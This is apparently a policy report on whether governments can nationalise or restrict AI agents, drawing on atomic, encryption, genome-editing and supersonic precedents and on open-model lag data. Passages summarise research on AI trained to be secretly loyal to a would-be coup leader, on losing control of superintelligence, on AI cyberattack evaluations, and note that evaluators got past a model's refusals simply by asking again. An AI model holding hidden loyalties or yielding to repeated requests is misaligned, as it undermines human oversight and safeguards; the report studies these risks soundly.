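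Yet China has not reserved its best models for the state. Private companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba develop them, and both have published the weights of many of their models, which gives up control over who uses them. The government wants AI to be used throughout the economy and foreign customers to depend on Chinese technology. China's example suggests that legal power matters less than whether a government wants exclusive control.

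### The case for a single project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state-led project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to become capable of doing AI research and then to improve very quickly, until it gave its owner a decisive military advantage. He argued that a start-up could not protect such a system from Chinese spies and that a private chief executive should not command it. In his view, a government project could guard the weights, put the system under a military chain of command, and use a secure lead over China to slow down for safety work at the most dangerous stage.

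Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would start some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected companies to join more or less voluntarily, in a relationship like the one between the Pentagon and its aircraft makers, rather than be taken over by soldiers. His argument depends heavily on the speed of progress. If abilities improve gradually and rivals stay close behind, the leader has no brief period in which it can safely wait.

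The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, endorsed a similar idea in its November 2024 annual report. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. The government would give AI, cloud and data-centre companies multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon would give AI supplies its highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act. Despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project, the commission did not propose to stop those companies selling to the public. By funding faster private development, its plan might well increase deployment.

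In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke expected the US government to want more control over AI as the technology became more important to national security. They thought a complete takeover would be legally difficult and would slow innovation, so officials would instead combine lighter measures, such as security requirements and influence over management, and add more as needed.

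Events in 2026 fit that forecast well. Officials gained early access, reportedly chose customers and discussed taking shares, while the companies stayed privately owned. But the forecast was fairly safe, because almost any new regulation of AI would support it. It also attributes gradual control to weighing security against innovation, whereas the dispute with Anthropic looks more like a contract disagreement that escalated.

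A joint project could in principle include rivals as well as allies. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international institution that alone could develop advanced AI. Member states would ban such development everywhere else and share the benefits. This is the only arrangement in the table that could remove foreign competitors as well as domestic ones, if the countries able to build frontier models joined. A project limited to Western allies would exclude China and give it more reason to speed up its own AI development.

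### The case against centralisation

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, tentatively concluded that Western developers should not be merged into a single project. Merging them would end the race between them, but it might intensify the race with China by making the effort look like a military programme. Davidson and Hadshar were also unsure how merging would affect security. A single project would have fewer places to defend and more government help, but foreign spies would try harder to get into it.

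Their main objection was that a single project would concentrate power. Several developers can check each other, since customers can leave one that behaves badly and no single group has the best system to itself. The objection is weaker if one company is about to pull far ahead, because a private monopoly would also concentrate power, with fewer democratic checks.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, explains how concentrated power could become dangerous. Anyone who seizes a country today needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who may refuse. AI systems that could do those people's work would remove that check. They might be openly loyal to one leader, or trained to be secretly loyal. A small group might also have exclusive access to AI abilities such as hacking or military planning. The paper recommends independent audits, rules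 that stop AI systems from helping with a coup, and giving several bodies access to the strongest models. A state project could adopt all three, but secrecy would make them harder to verify.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Katzke and Gideon Futerman, disputes the military argument. It argues that if superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage, rivals have good reason to fear the project and may attack or sabotage it. Losing control of such a powerful technology would be catastrophic for the winner too, and whoever ends up in charge of it could endanger democracy. The paper concludes that the assumptions behind a race are also reasons not to run one, and that countries would do better to cooperate if each could verify that the others were holding back. Someone who doubts that verification is possible could accept all these warnings and still consider racing the lesser evil.

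Adam Thierer makes a general objection to government control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that every major revolution in communications technology has brought calls for central management or state ownership, always in the name of safety, security, jobs or sharing the wealth. This pattern is a reason to ask for evidence before granting such powers, but it doesn't show that AI is no more dangerous than earlier technologies.

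### Would the state itself hold back?

A monopoly would remove the commercial pressures described so far. A state project would not need sales to pay for its computing, and no domestic competitor could overtake it by being less careful. It could keep its best model in a secure building for a year while researchers tested it. But governments have their own military and economic reasons to deploy agents, and the dispute with Anthropic is the best available evidence of how strong those reasons are.

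In that dispute, the government wanted to remove limits that the company wanted to keep. Copp and Duncan report that the military had used Anthropic's AI in the raid to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Freedom Bunker, relaying CNBC, reports that the Pentagon also used it to support operations in the Iran war, even after talks with the company had collapsed. When the Pentagon decided to remove Claude, it switched to other developers' models instead of using less AI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a rapid transfer and the first deployments of frontier models tuned for military work. The Pentagon set itself a deadline of 30 September, seven months after Trump's ban. Fable's users had lost access to it within hours, but few had come to rely on it.

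A state that owned the model would no longer need a developer's permission to use it, which would remove one existing check on deployment. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" does not mean that officers would use an agent recklessly. The Pentagon denied any interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement, and its position fits the usual practice of letting elected governments decide how to use military equipment.

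Penalties would not replace that check, because a government gains nothing by fining itself. Officials would answer to Congress, the courts and voters, who all find it hard to supervise secret programmes. Competition with foreign rivals would still put the state under pressure to hurry. The government would also have a reason to license agents to businesses, because they might bring economic growth and tax revenue.

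Whether a state monopoly would make people safer depends on where the danger comes from. It could sharply reduce misuse by criminals, since far fewer people would have access to the strongest models. It would do less to prevent accidents during development, since a government laboratory testing its agents' hacking skills could have caused something like the Hugging Face breach. The riskiest military uses would probably continue or grow, while the agents that process invoices and answer customers would be the first to be shut down.

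The commission's plan and Aschenbrenner's both leave this problem largely to the officials in charge. Before creating a state project, Congress could instead restrict what it may do, for example by requiring human approval for the use of force and giving outside inspectors access. Rozenshtein blames the lack of such rules for the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, since the company would have been more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had already limited autonomous weapons and surveillance.

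## What earlier bans and state monopolies achieved

From 1946 to 1954 the United States had a state monopoly on atomic power, in which the federal government owned almost every plant that made nuclear fuel and kept commercial companies out. It has also restricted exports of encryption software and, since 1973, banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land. Dozens of countries forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. These restrictions varied widely in what they prevented and in how long they lasted, from less than ten years to more than fifty.

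### How researchers choose their cases

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how often states and companies have held back from pursuing a technology. Weapons that governments failed to control are easier to remember than technologies that nobody built. His examples include a Soviet forerunner of the internet, radiological "death dust", and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima one. He also counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which they abandoned. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases and says many need much more analysis.

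A list this long can also exaggerate restraint. Maas includes electric cars, which he says lost the American market in the early twentieth century because buyers found petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. The electric cars' short range seems at least as good an explanation, and a product that loses to a better one is not a case of restraint. Maas accepts that motives are hard to separate. In some of his cases, people apparently gave up because a project looked too costly or unlikely to work. Worries about risk, treaties or public opinion seem to have been decisive in only a few.

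The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower test for its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It collects cases in which someone could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching earlier writing, then pick promising ones to study. By 2023 they had investigated three: geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate), nuclear power in countries that restrict it, and "challenge trials", which would have tested Covid vaccines by infecting volunteers.

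The researchers looked for cases of restraint, so all three of their cases show it. These cases show that restraint is possible and how it came about, but not how likely it is. Thirty successes could come from forty attempts or from four thousand. Calculating a success rate would require a list of attempted restrictions, compiled without knowing how they turned out. Atomic energy, encryption, genome editing and supersonic flight are also a poor sample, because each is famous for a statute, a lawsuit or a scandal.

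### The American monopoly on atomic energy

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all the country's fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Nobody else could own a plant that produced it, except for research facilities too small to supply a bomb within a reasonable time. Anyone who sold mined uranium ore needed a licence. The Commission could hire private firms to run its plants under frequent inspection.

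The U.S. Congress also revoked patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, with compensation for the owners. Newman and Miller's *Patents and Atomic Energy* describes a bitter struggle over these clauses between the demands of security and private property. But companies gave up little immediate income, because no reactor yet supplied electricity to customers. Congress wrote in the Act that nobody could yet determine how civilian use of atomic energy would affect society.

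Within the United States the monopoly held. A company could hardly have hidden a uranium enrichment plant, and it would have needed ore that the government licensed. The monopoly did not stop other countries from building the bomb. Soviet spies had obtained design information during the war, before the Act existed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Britain had contributed scientists to the wartime project but lost access to American research under the Act. It decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. France and China followed in 1960 and 1964. Most of the other states that considered building a bomb gave up, but alliances, treaties and inspections probably contributed more to that than American ownership rules did.

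An official history from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes the 1946 arrangement as a "virtual Government monopoly" and attributes its creation and its end to the Cold War. By 1954 American officials worried that other countries would build civilian reactors first and gain influence by exporting them. Congress ended the monopoly on technical data that year and, according to the NRC, made a private nuclear industry an urgent national goal.

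Electricity companies were wary of the invitation because they feared ruinous claims after an accident. In 1957 Congress capped their liability and promised up to $500 million of public money on top of private insurance. The government had to coax companies in, so commercial pressure was not the main force that ended the monopoly. The state also gave up control in stages. It kept ownership of nuclear fuel until 1964, according to the legislative notes that CustomsMobile reproduces, and it has never allowed private ownership of nuclear weapons.

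### Encryption exports in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law classed strong encryption software as a munition, because foreign governments and criminals could use it to hide from American intelligence. By the early 1990s, companies could readily export mass-market products only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has 3 × 10²⁶ times as many.

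Large companies obeyed the US limits on exporting encryption. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a version with 128-bit encryption at home and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message encrypted with the foreign version in eight days, using about 120 ordinary workstations. Foreign customers could see that they were buying a weak product. Industry groups estimated that American companies would lose tens of billions of dollars in sales, although these groups had a strong incentive to estimate high.

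Individuals were much harder to control. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a program for encrypting email, and people soon copied it abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years on his case and dropped it in 1996 without charges. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, because the rules did not cover printed matter. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition of a newer version and rebuilt the software. Foreign companies also wrote their own programs, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

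Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but officials told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech. A federal appeals panel agreed with him 2–1 in May 1999, objecting that officials could refuse a licence without fixed standards or review by a judge. The court withdrew that ruling so that a larger panel could hear the case. Before it did, in January 2000, the Commerce Department let companies export most retail encryption products of any key length after a single technical review, and let programmers publish source code if they notified the government.

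Because the government retreated, Bernstein never got a binding ruling from the appeals court, and a judge dismissed what remained of his suit in 2003. Legion's case over Anthropic's models ended the same way. Emil Michael of the Pentagon has cited the encryption controls as a precedent for using export law on AI companies. They are a legal precedent, but they are weaker evidence that such controls last, because free copies, foreign products and online shopping's need for strong encryption turned most of the industry and much of Congress against them.

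For most of a decade, the controls still kept many people outside the United States on encryption that an intelligence agency could break, since few of them looked for a better program. The policy also did lasting harm. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick modern browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, because programmers had never removed support for them.

### Heritable genome editing

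Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and the resulting child can pass the change on. In a 2020 survey of national policies, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited starting a pregnancy this way, five of them with exceptions. No country expressly allowed it. The United States bans it indirectly. Since late 2015, Congress has put a clause in its annual spending laws that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of the technique, and nobody can lawfully begin a trial without the agency's review.

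In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born the next year. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade what he did, but they carried no criminal penalty. A court therefore convicted him of practising medicine illegally, after finding that he had forged ethical approval, and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000). China then made implanting an edited embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

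He Jiankui had kept the pregnancy secret from the authorities, although several foreign scientists knew or suspected. The public found out when a journalist came across his entry in a clinical trial register, just before he was due to speak at a conference. He wanted recognition, so he would have revealed the work anyway. A clinic that wanted only fees might have stayed hidden much longer, and nobody can rule out that one has.

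No one has publicly confirmed another birth from an edited embryo since 2019. Many scientists condemned the experiment immediately, and a researcher who is condemned in this way can lose funding, colleagues and access to journals. The incentive is also modest, because most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can already have a healthy child by screening several embryos and choosing an unaffected one. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists human genetic engineering as a plausible case of restraint that the group has not investigated. Commercial interest may still test that restraint. In late 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, announced it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing.

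### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the American government tested the public's tolerance by flying military jets over Oklahoma City, producing 1,253 booms in six months. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) attributes the agency's 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over land to the backlash against tests like these. Researchers could not say what level of boom people would accept, so the agency banned supersonic speeds rather than setting a noise limit. Even then it foresaw that an aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and it allowed special permits for testing.

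The Heritage Foundation's *It's Time to Let Supersonic Flight Soar Again* suggests that national pride may also have played a part in the ban. Congress had cancelled America's own supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later the ban closed most of the American market to Concorde, its British and French rival. However, complaints about sonic booms began while the American aircraft was still in development, so officials did not invent them as an excuse after it failed.

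Anyone could hear a violation, and airlines complied, though they also had little reason not to. The Congressional Research Service's *Supersonic Passenger Flights* reports that Concorde used almost three times as much fuel per passenger mile as ordinary jets and often flew less than half full. Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, bought it, and they struggled to make consistent profits even though their governments had written off its development costs. Restrictions explain some of this failure, because various countries prohibited nearly half the planned routes. That left a small fleet flying mainly across the Atlantic until 2003.

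President Trump ordered the FAA in June 2025 to repeal its ban on supersonic flight over land. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* gives the deadline for a proposed rule as 3 December 2025, but the agency published it seven months late, on 2 July 2026. The rule would allow any speed as long as the boom raises air pressure at the ground by less than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom measured nearly 2 pounds per square foot. Boom Supersonic, an American company, had shown in February 2025 that a pilot can choose a speed and altitude at which the atmosphere bends the shock wave back upwards before it reaches the ground.

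The ban on supersonic flights over land is still in place despite the order to lift it. The House passed a bill to lift it in March 2026, but the bill was still waiting in the Senate in June, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). The FAA still has to write rules on take-off and landing noise before a supersonic airliner can enter service, and it hopes to finish by mid-2027. In late October regulators were still considering lifting the ban, according to AVweb's *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida* (2026). Environmental groups will probably oppose the change, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026).

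### The four cases compared

| | Atomic energy | Encryption exports | Heritable genome editing | Supersonic flight over land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | Little in 1946, uncertain in 1954 | Large, and rising with online trade | Small so far | Doubtful; Concorde seldom paid |
| Detecting a violation | Easy: large plants and rare materials | Easy for a company's product, very hard for a copied file | Hard unless someone reveals it | Easy: people hear it |
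| Substitutes and foreign suppliers | Coal and oil; Soviet and British programmes | Hundreds of foreign products | Embryo screening | Ordinary jets |
| Duration | 8 years for industry, 18 for ownership of fuel | Strict limits until 2000 | Still in force | 53 years so far |
| What ended or sustained it | Rivalry with other states ended it | Free copies, foreign competition, lawsuits and industry pressure ended it | Professional norms, criminal law and low profits sustain it | Weak demand and slow rule-making sustained it; quieter flight may end it |

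### How far the cases apply to AI agents

Like encryption software, and unlike plutonium, an AI model's weights can be stolen without removing the original, so the owner may not notice. If a developer publishes the weights, officials face the same problem they had with PGP. The comparison is weaker for the largest models because running them takes expensive chips, whereas PGP ran on any home computer. This dependence on chips makes frontier AI a little more like atomic energy, which needs uranium.

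Chips have many innocent uses. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, points out that a half-built nuclear power plant is easy to recognise, while an outsider may not be able to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine. The Atomic Energy Commission could also support research without enabling weapons by handing out samples of nuclear material too small for a bomb. But a single AI model may write invoices for one customer and attack a network for another, so a government could not release the civilian part and keep the military part to itself.

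Software sold by subscription is easier to control than the software of the 1990s. Netscape could not recall a browser from a customer's computer, but Anthropic withdrew Fable from every user within hours because it ran the servers. A hosted agent therefore resembles Concorde, which needed permission from each country it flew to. The encryption case probably understates the strength of restrictions on hosted models but gives a fair idea of what would happen with open-weight ones.

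The genome-editing case is the most relevant to the use of banned agents inside a company. He Jiankui worked in secret with a small team, much as a developer could run a banned agent in its own data centre. He gained nothing until he announced his work, whereas a company that secretly used an agent to speed up its research could profit for years. But some of He's colleagues knew about his project and could have reported it, and a developer's staff would also know about an internal agent. A government that wanted to detect hidden use would do well to protect and reward employees who reported it.

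The FAA prohibited supersonic speeds because it could not define an acceptable sonic boom, and it took more than fifty years to propose a limit on the boom itself. The American AI bills also use a proxy for danger, in their case computing thresholds, which could keep blocking harmless models long after developers have learned to make large ones safe. Orders that lapse unless officials renew them, like the FRONTIER Act's suspensions, are less likely to remain in force after the reasons for them have gone.

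A ban on agentic AI may also need to be more complete than earlier bans. Korzekwa notes that the risks of past technologies mostly grew with the amount built, so two nuclear plants were about twice as worrying as one. Preventing nine-tenths of the plants would therefore have removed most of the danger. The same success rate would not be enough if a single AI system could cause a worldwide catastrophe. It would still do a lot of good against fraud or ordinary hacking by agents, where harm does grow with use.

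### Does commercial value defeat restraint?

A restriction on a valuable technology continually costs some people money, and they can afford lawyers and lobbyists. They can also look for gaps in the law or move abroad. The people it protects each gain a little and seldom organise. On this view, governments can keep a technology out of use only while it is worth little, and the four cases mostly fit. The encryption rules were loosened when online trade made them expensive, while the bans on gene-edited babies and sonic booms have lasted in markets that hardly exist.

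A restriction can also keep a technology from becoming valuable. Korzekwa writes that American nuclear plants at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition slowed construction, companies learned less, and costs rose. Judging only by the later prices, someone might conclude that nuclear power had never been worth much. Concorde's poor sales could likewise reflect either its low value or the restrictions on it.

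The effect would be weaker for AI agents, since companies already earn billions from them and can improve them in internal tests. Korzekwa is very uncertain how much limits on deployment would slow the development of dangerous systems.

The three cases that AI Impacts studied are meant as counterexamples. Korzekwa estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1–10 trillion a year, and that challenge trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, saving many thousands of lives. He also acknowledges the main weakness of these cases, which is that a company isn't resisting temptation if the benefit would go to other people. Nobody could charge the world for a cooler climate, and it isn't clear that Pfizer would have earned more by finishing its vaccine a month sooner. He expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering.

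Nuclear power in Germany is probably the strongest counterexample, because identifiable companies lost profits they were already making. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government permanently closed eight of the country's 17 reactors and set closing dates for the rest. The owners had already paid to build the reactors, so each further year of operation would have been profitable. They complied, though they sued and in 2021 won about €2.4 billion in compensation. The energy crisis caused by Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last three closures by only three and a half months, to April 2023.

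The German case shows that a single accident on another continent can make a government determined enough to close a profitable industry. Korzekwa finds that opponents of a technology go on citing such accidents for decades, and opponents of agentic AI could cite the Hugging Face breach in the same way. He also thinks bans persist because regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful. American officials deciding about AI also have the opposite fear, that they will be the ones who let China win.

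In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre calls for governments to prohibit AI that is at once autonomous, general and highly intelligent. He cites nuclear technologies and the bioengineering of humans as precedents where societies have set limits. The nuclear precedent suits his proposal better than it suits a total ban, because governments have promoted reactors while restricting bombs, and he would likewise keep powerful AI tools in use. That approach required an agreed boundary between reactors and bombs, and legislators have yet to find a comparable one for agents.

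More money is at stake in AI than in any of these cases where a company could collect it. AI Impacts puts the value countries gave up by restricting nuclear power at $1–10 billion a year, though Korzekwa says it sometimes reached tens of billions. Anthropic's revenue run rate alone is $81 billion, although revenue is not the same as the value a ban would destroy. Germany could also generate electricity in other ways and import more from its neighbours, including France, which gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors.

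## Whether restrictions hold while rivals and open models advance

If a country stops its own companies from deploying AI agents, customers and criminals may turn to agents from elsewhere, just as Germany could import electricity. How soon that happens depends on how closely other developers follow the leaders and whether governments can slow the followers down. Researchers have measured the gap in several ways, but the evidence on whether governments can slow the followers is weaker.

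### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed by four months the best closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. Epoch combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

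The result depends on what counts as catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with an older leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5).

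The average gap in scores was eight points. Since September 2024 the leading score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so eight points is about seven months of progress. Epoch also says the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

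*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures only hacking ability. It compares older closed models with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models of February, a lag of four months. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step job that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In its internal tests of open models from most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

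A model that in June matches the leading models from February may still be far behind the leading models of June. In April, AISI measured some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warns that its results do not predict whether open models will make similar jumps. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder.

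Other comparisons give lags of a similar size. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports about the same lag for open models on a test of interpreting furniture-assembly photos. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model 3.4 months older on another general index, from the company Artificial Analysis.

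| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models, many benchmarks, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| Chinese models, many benchmarks, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, simulated network attacks | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| Open-weight models, photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |

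Estimates of the lag differ partly because developers release models weeks or months apart, so a follower rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that researchers can compare the follower with the next leader above or below it, or fit smooth curves to both series, and that each choice gives a different lag. Percentage gaps are even harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models. Epoch's eight-point gap is also only about 5% of the leading score, yet it represents more than half a year's progress.

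For a deployment ban, it may matter more whether the followers' models are good enough to replace the banned ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. These models are also likely to be cheap. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long network attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model got less far. A business that lost access to American agents could therefore switch to foreign ones, unless the law also prohibited their use.

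### A twelve-month halt

If the United States halted deployment for 12 months while its rivals trailed by four, rivals that kept up their pace would reach the halted level after four months and could lead for the remaining eight. With a seven-month lag, they would lead for five months. With a 14-month lag, the longest in Epoch's record, they would still be behind when the halt ended.

This calculation assumes that the halted companies make no progress. A ban on deployment alone would let them go on training models and using them internally. They might end the year with their four-month technical lead intact, but rivals would have sold better products for eight months and taken customers from them. They would lose that lead directly only if the halt also covered development. The calculation also assumes that rivals want to deploy what they build and that the general lag holds for the abilities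 that matter.

The weakest assumption is probably that rivals will keep their pace. Researchers measured the lag while the leaders were selling new models and publishing research. Followers can learn from the leaders' models through distillation, which The Decoder suggests may help explain Kimi K3's weakness at the hardest hacking tasks. Once the leaders stop, followers have nothing newer to copy and would probably progress more slowly, so catching up could take much longer than the four-month lag implies.

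If rivals advance at a fraction *f* of their usual speed, they take *L*/*f* months to close a lag of *L* months. The table shows how long they would lead during the halt after catching up.

| Rivals' speed | Lead with a 4-month lag | Lead with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Usual speed | 8 months | 5 months |
| Three-quarters | 6.7 months | 2.7 months |
| Half | 4 months | none |
| One third | none | none |

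Rivals that are four months behind would overtake the halted companies if they kept more than a third of their usual speed. They would probably slow down in stages. While the halted companies' existing models stayed on sale, rivals could still distil them, so they might catch up quickly and then struggle to go further. An order that removed every model from the market would slow rivals sooner than a freeze on new releases. A rival that depends on American chips could keep using the chips it has, but could not expand without more.

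Rivals could also speed up. They would inherit some of the halted companies' customers, and perhaps some of their investors and engineers.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still stop the development of dangerous AI if they later decided they had to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt. He describes 15 developments that could make restraint much harder or impossible, and rates several as almost impossible to reverse.

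According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of only a few can then run it. Officials can find and watch a building with 100,000 chips, but they would struggle to find and watch every small business or laboratory with a rack of them. He therefore wants governments to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it. He considers a model dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly, help build another model that could, or be modified to do either.

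Training a model to a given ability also takes less computing each year as algorithms improve. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the low end, and in less than seven months at the high end. If progress continued at a steady rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only one after about eight years at the low end, and after a little more than two at the high end.

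The models in Epoch's data fit at least the lower estimate. OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored higher with less than a sixth as many. The two companies worked differently, and DeepSeek may have learned from others' models, so better algorithms don't explain the whole reduction. The cause hardly matters to a regulator, because the model ends up below the threshold either way.

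Some existing thresholds for training compute may already be too high. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train V4-Pro, just below the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk and about a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Yet V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's short hacking tasks. The European Commission can designate individual models that fall below its threshold, but the American bill would not let officials lower its own.

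Developers could also train a large model across many small clusters connected by the internet, each too small to attract an inspector. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled developer might disguise that traffic. Some models also get better results when they run for longer, so a model that looks safe after a short test could become dangerous if someone with enough chips lets it keep working.

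Governments cannot easily verify that a dangerous model has been deleted. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and saves further versions along the way. An honest developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a suspicious government, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If the weights are public, officials can do very little, and the developer's safeguards offer little help. AISI, for example, got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

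Barnett adds political obstacles to these technical ones. As businesses, armies and households come to depend on AI, stopping it becomes more painful, and the companies that sell it gain influence. Deployment therefore makes later restrictions harder to impose, even if no agent causes serious harm.

### Barnett's remedies and some objections

Barnett proposes measures to keep a halt possible without starting one. Governments would locate existing chips and require new ones to report their location and stop working if the owner disables the tracker. They would encourage small buyers to rent computing power over the internet instead of owning chips. They would also use export controls to limit how many countries have chip factories, and pay for research into hardware that can distinguish training from ordinary use. AI companies would have to report their chip stocks, any accidents and what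 their models can do, and whistleblowers would get legal protection.

He acknowledges the gaps. The monitoring hardware exists mostly as prototypes and would have to withstand attacks by states. Governments that foresee a ban might hoard chips, and few would open military data centres to foreign inspectors. Benchmarks translate poorly into levels of risk, so even a well-informed government might not know when to act. The programme also offers little to a government that is content to rely on liability and company reports.

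Moving small users onto rented computing would also strengthen a handful of cloud companies, even though Barnett counts corporate influence among the obstacles to restraint. Foreign buyers may not want chips that the US government can locate and disable. If they turn to Chinese suppliers, production will spread to more factories, which Barnett wants to avoid. His full regime would restrict research that improves general AI abilities, and in the United States that would probably revive the free-speech arguments made in the encryption cases.

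Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody can recognise the point of no return in advance. That is a reasonable case for cheap steps such as tracking chips, which export-control officers need anyway, but a weaker one for expensive steps, because the same uncertainty could justify almost any amount of precaution.

### Chip controls

American officials can't order DeepSeek to withdraw a model, but they can try to deny the company chips. A small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, using machines and memory from a handful of suppliers, so governments can control supply near its source. Chinese developers can still get American chips by buying them under licence or smuggling them, or can rent access to them in another country. Events in 2026 exposed weaknesses in the controls on all three routes.

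In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are a step below its best, to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. That is almost nine times Barnett's upper figure for training a frontier model. Tencent was approved for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

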